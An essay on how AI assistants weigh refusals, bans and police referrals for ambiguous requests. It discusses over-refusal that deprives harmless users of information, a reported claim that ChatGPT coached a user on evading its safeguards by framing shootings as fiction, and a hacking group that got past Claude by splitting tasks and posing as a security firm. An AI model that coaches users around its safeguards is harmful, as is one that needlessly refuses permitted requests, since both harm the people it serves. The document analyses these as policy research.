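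If only a tenth of the harmful people could give a convincing reply, the chance that someone who gave one was harmful would fall to about 0.06%, and the assistant could answer everyone who convinced it. Asking the question would then be worth about 70% of what a harmless user loses from a refusal, which is more than the trouble of answering most questions.

When the system can also give the bounded answer, the same question is worth only about 0.01, because harmless users can already get most of what they need from that answer. A good bounded answer can therefore make it nearly pointless to ask the question just to decide whether to trust someone. The question may still help the system find out whether to write about ventilation or dialogue.

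Assistants that weigh the value of a question before asking it have done well in experiments. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar method that satisfied users' preferences for household tasks 13–15% better than a specially trained model while asking a fifth as many questions. But users had no reason to lie in these tasks, as someone planning a poisoning would.

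### Trading one error for the other

Signal detection theory describes the trade-off between false positives and false negatives more exactly. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the typical example of judging whether a scowling face is angry or merely concentrating. Some angry faces scowl less than some concentrating ones, so any cut-off will produce mistakes.

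Suppose a detector gives every user a suspicion score. Harmful users score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The company chooses a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags everyone above it. If it lowers the criterion, it catches more harmful users but also flags more harmless ones. The distance between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations, is called discriminability, or *d′*. The company can miss fewer harmful users and also flag fewer harmless ones only if *d′* increases.

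If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the flagging example has a *d′* of about 4.7. The table compares it with a weaker detector for the same 10 million users.

| Detector and setting | Harmful users caught, out of 100 | Harmless users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *d′* = 4.7, original criterion | 95 | 10,000 |
| *d′* = 4.7, stricter criterion | 85 | 1,000 |
| *d′* = 2.4, set to catch 95% | 95 | 2.25 million |
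| *d′* = 2.4, set to flag 0.1% of harmless users | 25 | 10,000 |

The stricter criterion flags 9,000 fewer harmless people but misses about ten more harmful ones. It is the better choice unless missing a harmful user is more than about 900 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Real scores may not follow bell curves so far from the average, so these numbers are only rough estimates.

The best criterion depends on the base rate as well as on *B* and *H*. If one user in 10,000 is harmful and *H* is 400 times *B*, the assistant should refuse only when a harmful user is more than about 25 times as likely as a harmless one to send the message. For the provocative question, that ratio is 50 among adults but only ten among teenagers, so, as before, the assistant should refuse adults and answer teenagers.

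A low *d′* is realistic for language models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different background instructions. The average *d′* ranged from 2.25 to 2.46 across the kinds of instruction they compared most closely. Every model was more inclined to refuse when the instructions stressed refusing unsafe requests than when they stressed answering, but this difference had much less effect on how well the models told the two kinds of request apart. Telling a model to be careful therefore seems mostly to move its criterion. The evidence is thin for the three most advanced models, which were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

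Better models can have higher discriminability (*d′*). *AgentAbstain* (2026) measures whether AI agents recognise when they should not act. GPT-5.5 reached a *d′* of 1.78, compared with 1.37 for GPT-5.4. A newer DeepSeek model barely improved on its predecessor, from 1.27 to 1.32, but was noticeably more willing to act. A company that looked only at how often the DeepSeek models declined could easily mistake this greater willingness for better judgement.

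### Objections and replies

Expected-cost reasoning puts a death and a minor annoyance on the same scale, which many people find absurd or offensive. But a company that won't compare them still has to decide when its assistant will refuse. If the assistant refuses whenever more than 1% of senders mean harm, the company is acting as if a harmful answer were 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. The harm of a needless refusal, *B*, isn't always minor. For example, a refusal could leave a woman who fears that her husband is poisoning her without information she needs to protect herself.

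Researchers can also estimate thresholds from people's judgements about whole cases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* does this by having people weigh harms and benefits intuitively. This method doesn't settle whose judgement should count. The National Research Council thought that elected officials or their appointees should make such trade-offs in national security, but AI companies mostly make their own privately.

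Another objection is that rare catastrophes outweigh every other consideration. If an answer might help someone kill a million people, even a one-in-a-billion chance could justify refusal, and an assistant might refuse to help with biology homework. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably. The requirement to count only the harm an answer adds solves the homework problem, because a textbook explanation of how viruses copy themselves adds almost none.

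For more dangerous requests, a fixed limit may be better than weighing benefits against risks. Under *SIGMA*'s specification, the value of a response can never outweigh "a real risk of uplift toward mass casualties", whatever purpose the user gives. The word "real" has to exclude far-fetched risks, or the limit would also block requests that pose little danger. Some researchers with good reasons for asking will still be refused, which seems acceptable for a narrow set of requests.

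Nobody knows the base rate of harmful intent behind ambiguous requests. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't need to treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, so a decision maker can use a best estimate. The argument is sound, but a decision maker's best estimate can also be a prejudice expressed as a number.

A rough range is more trustworthy than a precise figure and often sufficient. The National Research Council reasoned that spies must make up far less than 1% of security staff, even if there were ten times as many as the press had reported. In the example with three responses, the bounded answer is best across a seventyfold range of *p*, so the company doesn't need a precise figure. If the best response changes within the plausible range, the company should admit that it is guessing.

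The most difficult objection concerns fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard and the other takes no part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court shouldn't convict him on that figure alone. An adult who is refused an answer because 0.5% of people who send the same question mean harm could make a similar complaint, and is much more likely than the prisoner to be innocent.

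One reply is that all evidence works by comparing a person with others. Even eyewitness testimony is convincing only because eyewitnesses in similar conditions are usually right. A better reply, for an assistant, is that a refusal isn't a verdict on the user. The assistant can decline a request without suggesting that the user is dangerous, and *SIGMA*'s specification requires this for requests that people usually make for harmless reasons. A referral is much more like a verdict, so it should rest on what the particular user has said and done.

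Group differences can make flags unfair even when nobody intends it. Pollanen shows that if the authorities watch one group more closely, its harmless members collect more recorded warning signs, and flags become less accurate for that group even if both groups are equally violent. The age example is similar. A company that flagged everyone who sent the provocative question would wrongly flag 5% of harmless teenagers and 1% of harmless adults, although the two groups were equally dangerous.

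## What wrong judgments have cost

Setting a good threshold requires good estimates of harm, and real cases give some idea of those harms. If an AI company fails to act on a dangerous user, that user may kill someone, and courts and reporters may examine the case for years. Acting against a harmless user leaves much less evidence, so most of what researchers know about that mistake comes from juvenile courts, clinics and records of what people read online.

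### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

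OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her for breaking the rules but didn't refer her to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for referral at the time.

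The account's user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and OpenAI staff debated alerting the police but decided against it, according to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). How they reached that decision is disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

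So the company did recognise her as a problem, but it failed to refer her case. She then opened another account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company found the second account only after her name became public.

### The old test and the new one

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had adopted its current test of imminent and credible risk, which doesn't require the user to spell out a plan. O'Leary says that under this test, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

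The change is sensible. Someone who wants a chatbot to write about a shooting doesn't need to tell it the date, so a test that looks for a plan in the chat will miss people who have made one elsewhere. But the new test still includes the word "imminent", and the attack came eight months after the ban. Either OpenAI now reads the word very loosely, or the account contained something more urgent than the public descriptions suggest. Under a loose reading, many more users would meet the test.

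O'Leary also writes that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which seems to place the start of that work before the attack. She doesn't mention anyone rechecking the accounts that reviewers had banned but not referred under the old criteria. Rechecking them would probably have been much less work than screening new conversations, and it might have brought this account up again before the attack.

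### What ChatGPT did, and what a call might have done

Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. By September there were 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that in the months before the attack, ChatGPT wrote the shooter a series of stories in which she committed gun violence, including a mass shooting in a mall. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had also advised her on how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

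OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny reports that in a court filing on 7 December, the company counted over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and more than 500 suggestions that the user seek professional help. These figures are a better defence of the model than of the company. A model that refuses 1,800 times is often doing what its maker wants, but hardly any ordinary user can have received that many refusals, and a reviewer might have noticed a problem from the number alone. Caution is warranted because some of the refusals may have come on the second account, which OpenAI hadn't connected to her, and some may have concerned sexual content. The judge mentions requests for violent sexualised fantasies from someone who described herself as a minor struggling with her mental health.

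OpenAI also says in the filing that, after a run of safe completions, she complained about the newer versions of ChatGPT and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to the company. If that is right, the stricter replies gave her less help, but they also meant that OpenAI could see less of what she was asking, and another company may have received the requests instead.

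OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police, because it isn't in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he is "deeply sorry" the company didn't alert the police.

The British Columbia government asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call to the RCMP, Canada's national police force, could have helped. Officers might have spoken to the family or checked the house for guns, and a warning in June would have given them eight months to do so. But the teenager might have told them she was writing fiction, and they might have found no grounds to do more.

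### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI's count of more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 doesn't show how the new criteria work. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a particular victim, how many led to an arrest, or whether the total had gone up since earlier quarters. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, but has no line for violence referrals.

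OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

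The lawyer's complaint is serious whether or not the charge is true. A chatbot's replies can prompt the user's next message, and a line that looks like a confession might be part of a story the chatbot was helping to write, so an investigator needs to see both sides of the conversation to tell the difference.

His detention began around 20 June, 54 days before his release. That was before the third quarter, so his case, the best-documented example of what the referrals achieve, isn't one of the 200.

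*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a case from March in which a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. This may be the cyberstalking case that OpenAI linked to. He noted her hobbies and the places she went, and described waiting for her in a gym car park and shooting her if she rejected him. He also claimed to have bought several guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and local police arrested him. He lost his job, pleaded guilty, and received eight years' probation with two years of electronic monitoring.

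His messages included nearly everything the old criteria required, including a victim, a method, a place and a deadline. The case shows that a referral can reach the right people quickly, but we can learn little from it about the harder accounts the new criteria are meant to catch, where the user never mentions such details.

Companies other than OpenAI also report users. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, a Florida woman faces a second-degree felony charge over violent ideas she described to Claude, after its maker, Anthropic, contacted the police.

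OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering July to December 2026, and another every six months after that. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to any particular figures. The most useful would be how many referrals led police to a weapon, a plan or a frightened victim, and how many ended with police closing the case after a conversation.

### Fantasy stories in Massachusetts

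In August 2026 prosecutors in Massachusetts charged a 17-year-old with murdering his mother and his 14-year-old brother. They say he had used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about the killing of his family, according to CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). The district attorney compared the stories to a Gothic novel, with invented characters and what-if questions. The teenager has pleaded not guilty.

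Nobody has yet proved that he killed anyone, so the case isn't a known false negative. Prosecutors haven't described ChatGPT's replies in detail, and it isn't public whether OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations.

Even if an assistant had received exactly what the district attorney described, the material would have looked much like what a teenager writing Gothic fiction would send, and many teenagers write about terrible events in families like their own. The most worrying information came from the boy's father, who told police that his son had had behavioural problems over the past year and that the family had hidden knives from him. A relative who knew about the knives and then saw the stories would have had good reason for alarm, but an AI company would have had only the stories to go on.

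### The conversations that came to nothing

In both cases, everyone now reads the chats knowing that people died. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out think that outcome was more likely than other people do, and mostly don't notice that the knowledge has influenced them. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

In a 1996 study by Susan and Gary LaBine, members of the public read about a therapist dealing with a possibly dangerous patient, a problem close to OpenAI's. The therapist did the same things in every version, but people who read that the patient later became violent thought the violence more foreseeable and were more likely to call the therapist negligent. A judge or jury in the Tumbler Ridge cases will face the same difficulty of judging an earlier decision while knowing what happened next. OpenAI faced it too when it decided, 16 days after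 the shooting, that it would now refer the account.

The criticism can be right even if it is made in hindsight. Staff argued about this account in June 2025, before anyone knew what would happen, so at least some of them apparently saw the danger at the time. Their debate is much better evidence of a mistake than anything people have concluded since February.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many similar accounts there were. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If one in 100,000 of them wrote violent scenarios like hers, that would be 9,000 people, and presumably nearly all of them would never hurt anybody. Reporting all of them to the police would be an easy decision if there were only 20. With 9,000, the police would have to visit many people for each attack they might prevent, and officers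 who find nothing on the first few hundred visits may stop taking the reports seriously.

OpenAI could estimate that number, because its reviewers know how many accounts they banned for violence in mid-2025 and how many of those they considered referring. It couldn't easily find out what all those people did next, but the counts alone would show whether Tumbler Ridge was one missed warning among a few dozen or among thousands.

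### When the system comes down on a young person

A mistaken referral can still lead to an arrest, as the school alerts in Florida and Tennessee did. Criminologists have studied what happens to young people after an arrest, because police and prosecutors can often choose how to handle the case. They can process it formally, by bringing the young person before a juvenile court, or divert it, by sending them to a programme such as counselling or letting them go with a warning.

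The strongest evidence comes from *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (2010), a review by Anthony Petrosino, Carolyn Turpin-Petrosino and Sarah Guckenburg for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social policy research. The review pooled 29 controlled trials involving 7,304 young people, in which researchers assigned some to formal processing and others to diversion, in most cases at random. The processed group went on to commit slightly more offences, although they should have committed fewer if courts frightened young people into behaving. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation in whether they reoffended and about twice that in how often.

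A tenth of a standard deviation is small. If half of the diverted group reoffended, roughly 55% of the processed group would. But formal processing is easier to justify if it prevents crime, and on average it didn't. Processing looked worst when compared with diversion that included services, so some of diversion's benefit may have come from the counselling and not from avoiding court.

Most of the trials are from the 1970s and 1980s. A later study, *Crossroads in juvenile justice* (2021), by Elizabeth Cauffman and colleagues, followed 1,216 boys in California, Louisiana and Pennsylvania for five years after they were first arrested, aged 13 to 17, for a moderately serious offence. The boys whose cases were formally processed were more likely to be arrested again and to be locked up, and they reported more violence. They also had more delinquent friends and were less likely to finish high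 school. The results didn't differ detectably by race or age at arrest.

These boys weren't assigned at random. Prosecutors may have chosen formal processing for the ones who worried them most, and those boys might have done worse anyway. Cauffman and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they couldn't adjust for something only the prosecutor had noticed. The older trials don't have that weakness and found effects in the same direction, so it's fairly likely that formal processing does some harm to young people with minor or first offences.

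Most of the young people in both studies had probably done what the police said, so neither study was strictly about false positives. Someone who had only made a joke might suffer more from an arrest, because the accusation would be unjust as well as frightening, or less, because the court might drop the case early. The research also left out the most serious crimes, so it doesn't support sending a teenager with a gun and a list of victims to counselling instead of calling the police.

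### A refusal, a ban and an arrest

The studies compare two ways of handling young people whom the police had already caught. An assistant's refusal differs from both, so the studies don't support the conclusion that treating a curious teenager as dangerous makes the teenager more dangerous, or that assistants should therefore refuse less.

Formal processing probably harms children through a court record, missed school, time with other offenders, and the way teachers and neighbours treat them after hearing about it. A refused question has none of these effects. When a model declines to tell a fifteen-year-old how much gas bleach and ammonia would produce, no one else has to know, and she can ask a chemistry teacher in the morning. She may feel insulted, probably more so if the refusal accuses her of planning something, but there's no evidence that being refused makes her more likely to hurt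 anyone.

A refusal deprives the user of information. In CarryOnBench, models gave harmless users only a fraction of what would have helped them, which suggests that this happens often when a request sounds alarming. The loss is usually trivial, but it is more serious for someone who needs the answer quickly, such as a parent who has already mixed two cleaning products and feels dizzy.

A mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken refusal and less than a mistaken arrest. The user loses past conversations and perhaps a tool they need for work or school, and knows that a company has judged them dangerous. OpenAI allows appeals, so it can correct a mistaken ban if the user explains and the reviewer believes the explanation. Even a correct ban ends the conversation that was showing the company what the person was thinking, and the person may carry on somewhere else, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker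 did on a second account.

The juvenile justice research applies once police make an arrest, but an AI company doesn't control what happens after it makes a report. One police force might send an officer to talk to the family, while another might hold a child overnight. The same false positive can therefore cause an embarrassing afternoon or disrupt somebody's life for months, and a company that refers users in many countries can't know in advance which will happen.

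### Help people stop seeking and questions they stop asking

False positives can also affect people no company has flagged. If users believe an alarming message might bring the police, some will keep quiet, including some who want help.

Many people tell chatbots things they might tell nobody else. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in their conversations, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Many people could therefore be harmed if reporting deterred them from talking, but no published study seems to have tested whether it does.

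Doctors have the nearest equivalent, because they too promise privacy with exceptions. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 Californian high school pupils to hear one of three recordings of a visit to the doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in the third. Of the pupils who heard either promise, 67% said they would be willing to seek care in future, compared with 53% of those who heard none. Of those who heard the complete promise, 72% said they would go back to that doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard about exceptions.

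An AI company's promise also has exceptions. The experiment suggests that an honest promise with exceptions is still better than silence, but that the exceptions put off about one teenager in ten. However, the pupils were imagining a visit, and people don't always do what they predict they will.

Requiring therapists to warn of threats may even have led to more killings. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take steps to protect people their patients threaten, and many American states then introduced a duty to warn. Griffin Edwards compared states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. This is only one study, and states that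 passed these laws may have differed in other ways that affected their murder rates. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a stricter duty to report must save lives. OpenAI has argued that it is not like a psychotherapist, and the comparison is less exact because nobody knows whether confiding in a chatbot calms violent people as therapy can.

Fear of being suspected can also discourage curiosity. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared how often people read 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the June 2013 news that the US government was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Readership fell abruptly, by at least a fifth, and he didn't find the same drop for articles on less sensitive subjects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a decline in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

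Reading an encyclopedia article on terrorism is legal and normally harmless, so the lost readers were very probably a kind of false positive, in that they treated themselves as suspects. Whether chatbot users behave the same way depends partly on how much they hear about referrals. With more than 200 referrals in a quarter among 1.2 billion users, an ordinary person has almost no reason to worry, but people don't usually work out the rate before deciding what to type. A few news stories about arrests could discourage them more than the policy itself.

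This chilling can also do some good, because someone looking for help with an attack may decide not to ask, and may then find the attack harder to carry out. But a novelist, a frightened spouse or a teenager troubled by violent thoughts may be easier to scare off than a person who has already decided to kill.

### Comparing the errors

The table sets a missed attacker beside three ways of wrongly suspecting a harmless user.

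| | Missed attacker | Needless refusal | Mistaken ban | Mistaken referral and arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Deaths or serious injuries | Usually a small loss of information, occasionally a dangerous one | Lost work and access, some distress | Detention, lost schooling or work, lasting stigma |
| Frequency | Apparently very rare | Probably very common | Unknown | Unknown, but at most a small number beside refusals |
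| Visibility | High after an attack, through courts and the press | Low, as the user often just leaves | Low, unless the user appeals | High for the person and their family, often low for everyone else |
| Reversibility | None | Good, if the user rephrases or asks elsewhere | Fair, through an appeal | Poor, even if prosecutors drop the case |

The worst single error is plainly to miss an attacker. No amount of annoyance to novelists seems equal to the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge. But a company chooses a policy, which will produce both missed attackers and needless refusals, and the comparison can look quite different when each kind of error is totaled. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand met a needless refusal each week, there would be 1.2 million a week. Even if only a tiny proportion of those refusals kept people from safety information or drove them away from help, the harm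 could matter.

How visible a mistake is probably distorts companies' decisions more than how severe it is. A missed attacker can bring 37 claims, an apology from the chief executive and a meeting with four government ministers. If someone stops asking about a frightening thought, the company never finds out. A company that learns only from its visible mistakes will therefore tend to grow more suspicious after each attack, with little evidence that it has become too suspicious. Mistaken arrests sometimes become visible, but people often blame the police or the school.

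Successes are hard to see too. If OpenAI refers a man to the police and nobody dies, the police may have stopped him from killing his son, or he may never have been going to hurt him. The Brazilian farmer could be either man, and a trial can establish what he planned without establishing what he would have done. Police findings would distinguish some cases, since a loaded gun and a written list are hard to explain away. In others, even a complete record of outcomes wouldn't show whether the referral had prevented a killing or jailed an innocent person.

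## Choosing a response

Three companies have published different policies for answering ambiguous requests. Anthropic starts from the people who might have sent the message. OpenAI starts from what the reply would let someone do, and the security company Irregular starts from the technical content of the request. All three approaches would let an assistant warn people about mixing bleach and ammonia. They differ more over how an excuse or a threat should affect the response.

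### A thousand people with the same question

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a description of the values and behaviour it wants the model to have, and published a new version in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine the range of people who might plausibly send the same message, say a thousand, and to choose the reply that would work best across the group.

The constitution applies this to questions about household chemicals. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, Claude should assume good intent if a user asks which ones could combine to make a dangerous gas, and give the information for the sake of public safety. If someone asks for instructions for making such a gas at home, "Claude should be more hesitant."

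Suppose a thousand people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. In this invented example, 700 are cleaning or clearing out a cupboard, 200 are curious, 60 are writing something, 39 are testing the assistant and one wants to hurt somebody. An answer worded as a warning helps the 700, satisfies most of the others, and gives the person who wants to hurt somebody only information that is already on the label.

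Now suppose a thousand people ask for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Hardly any would be cleaners, because cleaners want to avoid it. Most would be writers, testers and curious people, and perhaps ten would mean harm. If Claude withholds the steps, the ten lose something they could use, but the other 990 lose little, since even a novelist needs only a believable scene. The new wording has changed both who is asking and how much they lose from a refusal.

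Anthropic says Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the reply, and can grant others even if most senders mean harm, because the reply could do little damage. The threshold rule, which weighs expected harm against lost benefit, gives the same results.

Nobody has counted the thousand people, so a model has to guess the proportions, as in the example. The test works best for questions like the one about chemicals, where the right reply stays the same across a wide range of guesses.

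### Judging the reply

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" among the default behaviours for its models, followed by "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". The company's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also include the sentence "We assume the very best of our users", along with a warning that people who break the rules may lose access.

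OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what someone intends.

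Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that in many of the new examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious gap for ambiguous requests, because a model needs guidance in the difficult cases.

An AI system can assume good intent without giving users everything they ask for. OpenAI's main method for deciding how much to give is safe completion, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the problem with the previous method, which trained models either to comply or to refuse. They asked o3, an older OpenAI model, for the electrical details of a circuit that ignites a material used in fireworks. It answered in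 full when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when the same question began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". The model's response depended on the user's apparent intent, which a small change of wording was enough to alter.

Training for safe completion has two stages. In the first, the model learns from sample answers to choose between three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
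- general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if no part of the request is safe to fulfil

In the second stage, the model trains on many prompts and receives a reward for each reply. One automated grader scores how safe the reply is (*s*) and another scores how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a useful alternative. The table shows invented scores for replies to someone who asks how much gas bleach and ammonia would produce in a small bathroom.

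| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts and conditions that would fill the room | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and advice on storing the products | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The danger, the symptoms and what to do after an accident, without amounts | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe reply earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one earns very little. If the graders added the scores instead, the recipe would earn 1.0 and the flat refusal 1.1, so the model would have little incentive to give one rather than the other.

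The policy behind the safety score used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a model may describe in general terms how car thieves work, but may not coach someone through stealing a car. Under this test, a user's innocent explanation shouldn't make much difference, because a working method lowers the barrier just as much if the explanation is a lie.

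Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse even general information that it could give to anyone else if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm. Treating threats differently from excuses is sensible, because anyone can offer an excuse, true or not, while making a threat usually goes against the user's interests.

### How well safe completion worked

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and also GPT-5 with o3. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. On ambiguous prompts, the models trained with safe completion gave more safe replies in both comparisons, with GPT-5 nine percentage points ahead of o3.

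Human reviewers agreed with the automated graders. They read pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts without knowing which model wrote which reply or seeing OpenAI's policy. When the models differed only in training, reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

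The unsafe replies were also less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

OpenAI was testing its own method, and GPT-5 is more capable than o3 in other ways, so comparing the two probably overstates the benefits of safe completion. The comparison that changed only the training is better evidence, and it showed a smaller improvement in safety. It also showed a slight decline on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were minor. Safe completion seems to have made the models much more helpful without making them less safe overall, which is worthwhile even if it doesn't solve the problem.

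### Ignoring what people say they want

Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes a policy for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help. In its example, three leading models were given two prompts for the same task, which was to extract secret credentials from a computer system and then delete the logs. The models refused one prompt and complied with the other because the stated purposes differed.

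Irregular had experts rate requests as low, moderate or high in five respects, ignoring any purpose the user gave:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much harm could follow if the user were an attacker
- how much technical expertise the reply would show
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

A company can then set its own rule. A very strict one would allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit to defenders. The request for credentials fails both conditions, since the experts rated its risk as moderate and its benefit as limited. Irregular points out that such a rule would also block a lot of useful defensive work.

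Under the same approach, an assistant should withhold the working amounts of the chemicals, even from someone who says he is a novelist, because they would help a poisoner a great deal and add almost nothing to a parent's safety. It should give everyone the warning, which protects people and adds little to an attack.

The framework rates each request separately, which Irregular acknowledges is a weakness, because an attacker can divide a job into pieces that all look harmless. Irregular cites GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a hacking group that used Claude for espionage in 2025, partly by breaking its attacks into small tasks and posing as a security firm. Ignoring stated purposes would have made the pose useless, but the small tasks could still have passed as harmless.

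The table compares the three approaches. Its entries for Anthropic also draw on a passage about knives in the constitution. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who wants to use it to kill his sister. It may then stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if he claims he was joking.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The likely senders | What the reply would enable | The technical content of the request |
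| Effect of a harmless excuse | Makes a harmless purpose more likely, and shifts some of the blame to a liar | Doesn't make a dangerous detail safe | None |
| Effect of a stated wish to hurt someone | Refusal, then caution | Refusal, even of general information | None on the rating |
| Main weakness | Nobody knows the proportions | The model has to recognise which details are dangerous | Misses a task split into pieces |

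The approaches overlap more than their starting points suggest. Irregular's experts take likely senders into account when they consider how often legitimate users make a request, and Anthropic also considers how much harm a reply could do.

For ambiguous requests, a limit on content seems the most reliable part of these policies, because a model that completely misjudges the sender can still avoid giving out a working method. Imagining the likely senders is more useful for deciding how to speak to them, since it reminds the model that nearly everyone reading the reply is harmless. Outside cybersecurity, ignoring stated purposes altogether would go too far. If a man asks which products to keep apart and adds that he wants to gas his flatmate, his stated intent matters more than the chemistry.

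### General answers and safer tasks

A model can hold something back in several ways. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the 20 models' replies to OpenSafeIntent's ambiguous prompts by approach.

| Approach | Share of replies | Share of these judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |

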